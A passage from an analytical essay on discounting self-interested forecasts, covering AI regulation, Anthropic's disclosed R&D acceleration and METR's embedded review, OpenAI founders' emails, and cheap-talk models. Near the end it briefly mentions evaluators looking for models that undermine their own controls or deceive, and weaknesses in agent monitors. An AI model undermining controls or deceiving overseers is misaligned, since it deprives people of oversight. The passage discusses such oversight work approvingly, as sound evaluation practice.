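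The companies with the most to lose were large developers without a safety plan and those just above the threshold. Suppose that complying costs any company $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic. Karpf's charge that Amodei's proposals favor Anthropic is therefore somewhat plausible for fixed duties such as reports and audits, at least in comparison with mid-sized competitors, though OpenAI and Google can afford these duties as easily as Anthropic can.

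Some of the amendments Anthropic requested would have eased its own obligations. It wanted 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people responding. It also wanted to remove contractors from the whistleblower protections. SB 53 as passed has the 15-day deadline and leaves contractors out. The requests may have been sensible, but a company would want them whether or not they made anyone safer. Anthropic's support for liability after a catastrophe is better evidence of sincerity, since it would have to pay if its own plan failed.

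The table gives the condition on which each forecast depended, because a forecast whose condition never came about can't be marked right or wrong.

| Forecast | Condition | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (2023): OpenAI will stop operating in Europe | It cannot comply with the AI Act | Condition not met; OpenAI stayed |
| OpenAI (2024): engineers and founders will leave California | SB 1047 becomes law | Never tested |
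| Encina Advisors (2024): much of the AI industry will close or leave | SB 1047 becomes law | Never tested |
| Stoica (2024): Chinese open models will overtake American ones within a year | SB 1047 becomes law | Happened without the law |
| Anthropic (2024): Congress will not act in time | None | Right so far; open until August 2027 |
| Anthropic (2024): transparency alone may permit weak safety practices | A law requires little else | Some support from SB 53's first year |
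| Meta (2025): the code will throttle frontier AI in Europe | The code takes effect | No measure or deadline |
| OpenAI (2025): differing state laws could slow innovation without improving safety | States pass such laws | Three similar laws; nobody has measured a slowdown |

Opponents predicted large, visible harms, and supporters predicted modest benefits and manageable costs. The opponents' forecasts would therefore have been easier to refute, but most of them were about the effects of a law that didn't pass.

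### What happened in other industries

AI laws are too new to have a record of measured costs, but environmental and workplace safety rules have one. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared cost estimates made before a rule took effect with later estimates of its actual cost, for the 25 rules where they found both. They called the earlier estimate accurate if it was within 25 percent of the later one. The earlier estimates of total cost were too high for 12 rules, too low for two and accurate for five, and the evidence on the other six was unclear.

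The paper's summary lists the 12 overestimates with six underestimates, and people often repeat those two numbers together. But the six are underestimates of cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed. The version published in 2000 covered 28 rules and found 15 overestimates and three underestimates of total cost.

These were nearly all regulators' forecasts. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's estimates because companies have a reason to exaggerate, so the result doesn't measure how much companies exaggerate. It does show that people with no wish to make a rule look expensive often overestimate its cost. Sometimes regulators failed to foresee a cheaper technology. In other cases the rule cost less because companies didn't fully comply or because there was less pollution to remove than expected. Of those cases, Harrington and colleagues write, "Society pays less, and it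 gets less." The same could be true of SB 53, because having companies publish plans they have already written will cost very little and may not change much.

Industry's own estimates have a worse record. Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges collected a dozen cases for The American Prospect in 1997, mixing forecasts by companies, consultants and government agencies. In the late 1970s the chemical industry predicted that controlling emissions of benzene, which causes cancer, would cost $350,000 per plant. Soon afterwards the plants found a way to use other chemicals, which cut the cost to almost nothing. Car makers expected a limit on the gases in air conditioners to add between $650 and $1,200 to the price of a car, but it added between $40 and $400. When the government proposed a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, the head of Firestone's plastics division said the proposal put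 the industry "on a collision course with economic disaster". The government imposed the limit, and the price of the plastic made from vinyl chloride rose by about 6 percent.

One case closely resembles the Encina study, except that the forecast included a number others could check. In 1990 the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author wrote a report for the Business Roundtable, a group of large American companies, on proposed changes to the Clean Air Act. They predicted that at least 20,000 people would lose their jobs, mostly through the closing of ovens that make coke for steel. Congress passed a stricter version. Over nearly seven years, fewer than 7,000 workers received the aid it provided for people who lost their jobs because of it, and none of them came from a closed coke plant. Some people who lost their jobs may not have claimed the aid, but the main effect they predicted did not occur.

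Forecasts of the cost of cutting sulfur dioxide emissions give a rough idea of how much a company's interest adds to ordinary forecasting error. Before a market in pollution permits opened in the 1990s, industry expected a permit for one ton to cost $1,500, twice the Environmental Protection Agency's forecast of $750. In 1997 permits sold for about $100. The price was low partly because the supply of permits was unexpectedly large, but Goodstein and Hodges put the real cost of compliance at a half to a quarter of the agency's forecast, and a quarter to an eighth of industry's. A 1980 study of five rules found a smaller difference. Industry had overestimated the cost of equipment in four cases and the agency in three.

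Goodstein and Hodges may have overstated their case. Harrington and colleagues objected that some of their comparisons were between an early forecast and a later one, not between a forecast and actual spending. Goodstein and Hodges also found that costs are not always lower than expected, because cleaning up existing pollution tends to cost more than planned. In 1972 the government thought that the country needed $12.6 billion worth of sewage treatment, but by 1981 it had spent more than $160 billion.

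There is also a statistical objection, which applies to regulators and companies alike. Simpson argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011; journal version 2014) that unbiased forecasts of cost will usually turn out too high. Costs can't fall much below zero, but they can occasionally be enormous. An unbiased forecast of the average has to allow for those rare cases, so it will exceed the actual cost in most others.

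Suppose a certain kind of rule costs $50 million in three cases out of four and $250 million in the fourth. The average cost is $100 million, so an honest forecaster who can't tell the cases apart predicts $100 million every time.

| Rule | Forecast | Actual cost | Forecast divided by actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $50 million | 2.0 |
| B | $100 million | $50 million | 2.0 |
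| C | $100 million | $50 million | 2.0 |
| D | $100 million | $250 million | 0.4 |
| Total or average | $400 million | $400 million | 1.6 |

The four forecasts add up to exactly what the rules cost, although three of them were too high. The average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.6, but this isn't evidence that the forecaster exaggerates by 60 percent, because an overestimate can raise the ratio without limit and an underestimate can't lower it below zero.

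Simpson therefore tested for bias by checking instead whether forecasts rose one for one with actual costs across 18 rules. He did not find clear evidence of bias, but with so few rules he could easily have missed it. He thought the forecasts' inaccuracy was the clearer problem.

This makes the record of overestimates weaker evidence of industry bias, but it probably doesn't explain the whole record. If honest forecasts are too high three times out of four, as in the example, 12 in a row would be too high only about 3 percent of the time (0.75¹²). Goodstein and Hodges found 12 out of 12, though their cases were not a random sample, so the true probability is higher. Still, Simpson's argument requires an occasional rule that costs far more than expected, and Goodstein and Hodges's list of rules for preventing pollution doesn't contain one.

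The argument can defend opponents of AI regulation who said how likely they thought the harm was. Someone who thought SB 1047 had a 10 percent chance of driving out much of the industry could reasonably have opposed it, even though such a warning would turn out wrong nine times out of ten. But OpenAI and Encina gave no probabilities. OpenAI wrote that the bill "would" lead engineers to leave, and Encina wrote that companies "will" go.

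The chemical maker DuPont was once in a position somewhat like Anthropic's. It seemed enlightened about limits on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. But Harrington and colleagues point out that it owned patents on several promising substitutes and may have seen the limits as a chance to win customers from competitors. Even so, early official forecasts of the cost of replacing the gases were too high.

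## Where a company's private estimates can be compared with its public ones

The public wording of a forecast rarely shows whether the speaker was shading it for an audience or sincerely believed something convenient and wrong. A scorer can separate the two if an internal document from about the same date answers the same question. Call the public estimate *q*, the private one *p* and the eventual result *x*. The public error then has two parts:

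*q* − *x* = (*q* − *p*) + (*p* − *x*)

The error in a company's public forecast can be split into two parts. The first is the gap between its private and public estimates, which points to shading. The second is the error in the private estimate. Suppose a company tells investors that a product will be ready in six months, its engineers privately expect ten, and it takes 14. The public forecast was eight months too early, with four months coming from shading and four from the engineers' error. If the engineers wanted an early date, their error is consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with bad luck.

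Private estimates are not always candid either, because the writer may want to persuade a reader, such as a manager who controls the budget.

### The factor of two

The best recent case concerns AI R&D acceleration, which is how much AI systems speed up AI research by doing part of it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

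Anthropic said in its risk report, published on August 14, 2026, that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR worked out that research was 1.97 times as fast by one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

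The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Both omissions made the threshold look further away. A company that privately sees a 40 percent chance that it has crossed a threshold can truthfully say it probably hasn't, but a regulator would want to know that probability.

Anthropic had an interest in staying below the threshold of two, because reaching it would have raised questions about its safeguards, but investors might have welcomed a higher figure. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, and METR was able to publish the comparison. Four weeks after the report came out, Amodei told the public that AI was advancing drastically faster. Neither action fits a plan to hide the acceleration. The omission is therefore evidence of mild shading in one document, or of careless drafting,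 and much weaker evidence of a policy of deception.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement therefore mattered less for immediate safety than it might seem.

### METR's own estimate

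Checking whether Anthropic's private estimate was accurate requires a measurement by someone outside the company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

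Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Outsiders can follow only the part of the evidence that comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analyzed the data in other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included every developer's models, the estimate was 1.4. The lower estimate might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their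 models more closely to benchmarks.

Access to unreleased models affected estimates of how much AI R&D was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a recent Anthropic system card had given a figure of about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. On this question, insiders were closer to the truth than well-informed outsiders, as they mostly were about progress in general.

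METR's estimate of two compares the current pace of improvement with an earlier pace, while Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" compares the company's research with what it would be without AI's help. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made it about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. By this rough calculation, Anthropic's public statement would still have been true in October. Its private estimate of just below two looks slightly too high, as the company itself suspected, so there is little error that motivated reasoning could explain. But METR was very unsure of the 80 percent, and the range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to change this conclusion.

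In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In an experiment it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent.

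A speedup of 12 for individuals could still be consistent with a speedup of two for the company. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, shows how. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, so the search for better methods must have sped up by more than two, perhaps by as much as three. Cotra then assumes that this search depends equally on researchers' labor and on the computing power available for experiments, so that

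speed of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power).

If AI multiplies only the labor, making discovery two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times as much.

Cotra warns that the result is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labor and computing power matter equally. If labor counted for two thirds and computing power for one third, the same acceleration would take only about three to five times as much labor. So the calculation shows only that the employees' answers are possible.

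Readers can't check most of METR's other evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive.

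Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't separate them, because anything that would help a competitor go faster would also shrink Anthropic's lead. The redacted material included details of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which are the private estimates that a scorer needs. Those forecasts will become less sensitive with time. If METR kept dated copies and published them a year later, readers could compare them with both the results and Anthropic's public statements.

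### Risk ratings and the share sale

METR had been less satisfied with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In it, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research and development. In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because few people answered it, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

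That mistake is small, but it shows how a private error can favor a company without anyone intending it. If "negative" meant that the model could not do the work, the mistake made the model look safer. People tend to check unwelcome figures more carefully than welcome ones, so errors that help them are more likely to go uncorrected. A single miscounted answer, however, could just as easily be due to chance.

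METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own later tests and the absence of any reports of the model automating a whole field supported that view. But METR thought Anthropic's evidence for that conclusion was inadequate, which someone who scored only the outcome would miss. Anthropic planned to revise the report. In an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support inadequate.

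In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A company that wanted only to reassure people would not have done this. But neither label has a number attached, so nobody can say how much the estimate rose or whether either label was accurate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, also notes that the company's best tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

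Anthropic addressed a different audience in November, when it was about to sell shares. The table shows how its statements about acceleration changed over three months, with METR's estimate for comparison. The statements and the estimate don't all measure exactly the same thing.

| Date (2026) | Where | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public risk report | Research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
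| August | Private version of the report | Just below two; exceeding two "plausible" |
| Late September | Technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November | Securities filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | Models improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 10 | Amended securities filing | Anthropic has met its threshold |

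In the amended filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one. Relying on expectations also makes the August report harder to judge. Readers cannot tell whether the company should have declared the threshold met three months earlier without knowing what it expected then, and nobody has published that.

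The amendment came five days after METR's assessment and four days after Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. The company may have changed its mind because of METR's findings or on its lawyers' advice. Buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a materially misleading statement in the offering documents, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The American law that protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to disclose anything investors might later complain they weren't told. It may also have expected investors to like the news, so the filing isn't clearly a statement against interest.

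### The founders' emails and Brockman's journal

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out a much older set of private documents, including emails among the founders and extracts from Brockman's journal, which readers can compare with what the founders were saying publicly at the time. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, left its board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in 2026.

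The private and public statements largely agree on the danger of AI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he told Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Many company leaders still give this argument for continuing, and Altman was making it privately before he had an AI company to defend.

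The gap between private and public statements is clearer on openness. When OpenAI launched, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, in January 2016, Sutskever told his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The private forecast was accurate. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2023 it released GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. This is the pattern that shading produces, with an accurate forecast inside the company and a more attractive one for the public, including the researchers OpenAI was trying to hire.

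OpenAI's launch announcement said that donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had suggested the figure in an email that November, saying OpenAI needed a number far above $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". The founders therefore chose it partly for how OpenAI would look beside its rivals. Musk promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide, so the figure was not necessarily a lie. By OpenAI's later account, however, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, so the announced figure was several times too high.

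One of Musk's private forecasts about OpenAI was wrong in a direction that suited him. In February 2018 he wrote to the other founders that Tesla, his car company, was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". He left the board that month, and OpenAI told the public that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest as Tesla did more work on AI. In December he put the chance of OpenAI mattering beside Google's DeepMind, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI did make such a change when it set up a profit-making arm three months later and soon raised $1 billion from Microsoft, so the December forecast was never properly tested. The February forecast was wrong, because OpenAI became Google's main competitor without Tesla. That error is consistent with motivated reasoning, but Musk was also trying to persuade his co-founders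 to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and he may have overstated his case.

Brockman's journal is closer to a record of what he believed, because he wasn't writing it to persuade anyone else. In November 2017, while the founders were arguing about control of a possible for-profit company, he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit. He added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. This fits Hedley's recollection that Brockman repeatedly asked that year how to raise money and win.

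OpenAI was still presenting itself to the public as a non-profit. In its April 2018 charter, it said it expected to need "substantial resources", but it did not mention creating a company with investors. It announced such a company in March 2019, 16 months after the journal entry. An outsider reading the charter would have thought this step less likely than Brockman evidently did.

OpenAI objected that Musk's side had picked misleading extracts from the journal. It said that Brockman was thinking through options during a difficult negotiation, and that Musk had himself agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a profit-making arm, which he wanted to control. The objection is partly fair, because people use journals to try out ideas they later reject, and someone who writes about what would be a lie may be trying not to tell one. But it doesn't remove the gap, because OpenAI's own defense was that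 its founders had been discussing a profit-making arm since 2017. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish when it answered the lawsuit in 2024, so its selection needs the same caution as Musk's.

In May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. OpenAI won, but the verdict doesn't establish whether the founders misled Musk or the public.

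### Who controls the evidence

Each of these sources shows outsiders a different part of a company's private views. The table compares the sources by who decides what becomes public and the possible consequences of a false statement.

| Source | Who controls what the public sees | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company risk reports | The company | Its reputation; in California, up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
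| Securities filings | The company and its lawyers, within disclosure rules | Lawsuits by investors, fines and, for deliberate fraud, prison |
| Court records | The opposing sides choose the extracts; the judge decides what to unseal | Prosecution for lying under oath; usually nothing for an old email or journal entry |
| Departing staff | The person leaving, within any confidentiality agreement | Lawsuits, future jobs and sometimes shares |
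| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator writes; the company can redact | The evaluator's reputation; criticism of the company may also cost it future access |

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company as its staff. Embedded evaluators are the only people in the table whose job is to compare the company's private evidence with its public claims while the question still matters, whereas the emails from 2015 to 2018 became public years later. But evaluators depend on the company for access, which has led to a dispute about whether METR is independent.

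Critics of METR have pointed to its personal and financial connections with Anthropic's founders. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former colleague on OpenAI's safety team. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $1.5 million to the center. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time was Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic himself. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had been offered a job there and declined it, and Benton has moved from Anthropic to METR.

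Controlling access gives the company influence over its reviewers even when no one is exchanging favors. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so readers can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company. METR warned that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. In 2025 it said that its review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

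METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they sell model use. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the study, and METR used most of them to analyze data. A colleague without a conflict of interest reviewed the work of the team member who had received the job offer. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

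METR's record provides some support for this account. It faulted both of Anthropic's 2026 reports on automated research, and it has published weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. But METR could still be biased toward finding danger, because many people there took the work when they were already worried about AI, and an organization that evaluates risks matters more when the risks seem large. METR's agreement that the July models posed little danger is more persuasive than the same conclusion from Anthropic because it goes against both of these tendencies.

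Outside reviewers' terms of access have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's explanation of its new misalignment rating using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an arrangement in which six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings.

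Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its own evaluators include METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. METR meets the financial part of the standard more easily than Accenture, which is also Anthropic's business partner.

OpenAI has more assessors than Anthropic, but their assignments are narrower. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for models trying to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and will study whether training encourages this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. METR and Goodfire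 have separate assignments. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, but Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

These terms can be compared with Altman's promise on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program announced two months later as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, though he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The promise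 is so far unfulfilled, but Altman set no deadline, and OpenAI could still widen the access because the program is a pilot.

Giving evaluators better access would still leave everyone else relying on their judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to treat evaluators mainly as auditors, because researchers have no settled way of measuring the risk that people will lose control of AI. Financial auditors apply standards that other people can read and dispute. If AI evaluators base their conclusions on evidence that only they and the company have seen, other researchers can't find their mistakes or develop better methods.

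The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena would let Congress, rather than the company, choose which evidence to examine. Congress could obtain the unredacted assessment and Anthropic's internal forecasts, and question Amodei about them under oath. Legislators could keep the technical details confidential and still report whether the forecasts matched the company's public statements at the time.

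## How to use an insider's forecast despite the conflict of interest

Few listeners will see a company's internal forecasts. Most have the public forecast, some idea of what the speaker gains if people believe it, and the forecasts of people outside the company. If they also know how similar forecasts turned out, they can work out a correction to the public forecast.

### Truth, bias and noise

Suppose an insider forecasts how long a milestone will take. The report, *r*, equals the true answer, *x*, plus a bias, *b*, plus noise, *n*, which is the error the insider would have made with nothing to gain:

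*r* = *x* + *b* + *n*

A listener who knew the bias exactly could subtract it. A leader who always halves the true waiting time is as useful as one who always gets it right, once listeners know to double the figure. But listeners know only roughly how large the bias is. Call its average *μ* and its variance, a measure of how far it strays from that average, *σ*<sub>b</sub>². Let *σ*<sub>n</sub>² be the variance of the noise, *g* the outsiders' median forecast and *σ*<sub>0</sub>² the variance of the outsiders' error. If all the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is

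*w*(*r* − *μ*) + (1 − *w*)*g*, where *w* = *σ*<sub>0</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>0</sub>² + *σ*<sub>b</sub>² + *σ*<sub>n</sub>²).

The weight on the insider, *w*, stays below 1 even if the insider knows the truth exactly and the noise is zero, because the listener is still unsure how biased the insider is. That uncertainty makes the forecast less useful to the listener, just as the insider's own ignorance would.

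Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out a related model that the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia published in 2000. A manager sees a firm's earnings and chooses how far to distort the report, at some cost to himself. Investors don't know how much he wants to move the share price. He distorts the report more when they give it more weight, so they have to allow for that too. If the manager sees earnings without error, investors who know exactly what he wants give the report full weight. With the variance of earnings and the cost of distortion both set to 1, the weight falls to 0.68 if the standard deviation of investors' uncertainty about his motive is 1, and to 0.5 if it is 2. Doubling the cost of distortion raises the 0.5 to 0.68. This is a reason to trust a forecast more in a securities filing, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits, than on a podcast.

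### A worked example

Forecasts of dates tend to miss by multiples, so it helps to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose an insider says something will take 12 months, and 90 percent of the events in such forecasts take between one and three times as long as predicted. The natural logarithms of 1 and 3 are 0 and 1.10. Their midpoint, 0.55, corresponds to a multiple of about 1.73, so the corrected median is about 21 months. The middle 90 percent of a bell curve spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.10 / 3.29, or 0.33. This figure covers bias and noise together, because a record of misses doesn't separate them.

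Suppose outsiders' median is 36 months, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in logarithms, which gives a 90 percent range from 11 months to nine and a half years. The insider's weight is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.33²), or about 81 percent, and the combined median is about 23 months. The table shows how the result changes if the listener is more or less sure of the correction.

| Standard deviation of the insider's error (in logarithms) | Weight on the insider | Combined median | 90 percent range |
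|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 95% | 21 months | 16–28 months |
| 0.33 | 81% | 23 months | 14–38 months |
| 0.67 | 52% | 27 months | 12–60 months |

The last row may be the most realistic, because the range of one to three is only Todd's rule of thumb for leaders' six-month forecasts. He didn't say how often it held, and it may not apply to longer forecasts. The range also barely allows for milestones that arrive early, although OpenAI expected significant AI discoveries about 15 months later than they came.

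Outsiders' forecasts also need correcting. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030, but it reached 94 percent in September 2026. If the outsiders had a similar record and the listener therefore cut their 36 months to 24, the combined median in the middle row would fall from 23 months to 21. Outsiders also read leaders' interviews, so the two groups' errors are not really independent, and the true ranges are probably wider than those in the table.

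### Speakers who expect to be discounted

The formula assumes the bias is fixed, but a speaker who expects a discount can exaggerate more to offset it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information survives in cheap talk when the speaker and listener each anticipate the other's strategy.

In the simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 (a milestone is very distant) and 1 (it is very close). Every value is equally likely, and only the speaker sees the true one. The listener wants to act on the true number, but the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were 0.1 higher, and both know this. Exact reports can't work, because a speaker who saw 0.5 would say 0.6 if the listener believed the reports, and 0.7 if the listener started subtracting 0.1.

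The speaker can still credibly say which of two ranges the number is in. With a bias of 0.1, the ranges are 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. A listener who hears "distant" acts on 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "close" acts on 0.65, the middle of the upper range. A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 wants the listener to act on 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, and so doesn't mind which message to send. Speakers who see a lower number prefer "distant" and those who see a higher one prefer "close", so neither group has a reason to lie.

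The dividing line is at 0.5 minus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, so the lower range disappears and the speaker can convey nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, derives a general formula showing that three messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12. Whatever the bias, the speaker may also talk at random and the listener may ignore it all.

When people do listen, even two possible messages, "distant" and "close", reduce their average squared error by 63 percent if the bias is 0.1. "Distant" narrows the truth to a range of 0.3, and "close" only to a range of 0.7, so the message that goes against the speaker's interest is more informative. Listeners learn more when the head of an AI company says that something is years away than when the same person says it is coming soon.

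Motivated reasoners are easier to correct for than the calculating speakers in this model. If someone's hopes always add 0.1 to their forecasts, and they don't adjust when listeners discount what they say, a listener who subtracts 0.1 learns everything they know. Real leaders also speak repeatedly, and some of their forecasts can be checked against what happened, so they can lose credibility, which the model leaves out.

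*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the model to several listeners. Suppose a leader wants investors to think a milestone is 0.3 closer than it is, wants legislators to think it is 0.3 further away, and cares equally about both. In private meetings neither group would learn anything, because 0.3 is above the model's limit of 0.25 for informative communication. But if both groups hear the same public statement and interpret it the same way, any exaggeration hurts the leader with one group as much as it helps with the other, so the leader does best by telling the truth. In practice leaders rarely care equally about two audiences, but a statement that both will hear still deserves more trust than one meant for only one of them.

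### When silence is bad news

In cheap talk, a speaker can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an approach the economists Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which speakers can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. In these models, listeners can learn something from a speaker's silence.

Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely, and outsiders can check any score a company publishes. If outsiders assumed a silent company had scored 50, every company with a higher score would publish. The remaining companies would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

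The argument fails if the company may have no score to publish. Suppose outsiders think there is an even chance that it never ran the test. Then companies that scored below about 41 can stay silent and outsiders can't tell them from companies with no score. Outsiders should estimate a silent company's score at about 41, only a little below the average. If they are 90 percent sure that it ran the test, they should estimate about 24. A law that required every company to run the test would therefore let outsiders learn more from a company's silence, even if it didn't require anyone to publish.

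A company's silence is also weaker evidence of bad news when the company has other reasons not to publish. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment, that the evidence could help competitors, would have applied whether or not the evidence was flattering. To infer anything from silence, the audience also has to know which results are bad. A high figure for AI R&D acceleration alarms a regulator and may please an investor, so a company that withholds the figure could be hiding either a high one or a low one. Inferring bad news from silence is safer when the company certainly has the evidence, could release it without helping a rival, and would look worse to every audience if the news were bad. Whether a company has installed a safeguard by the date it promised fits these conditions well, unlike its internal forecast for its next model.

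### Analysts with a stake in the shares

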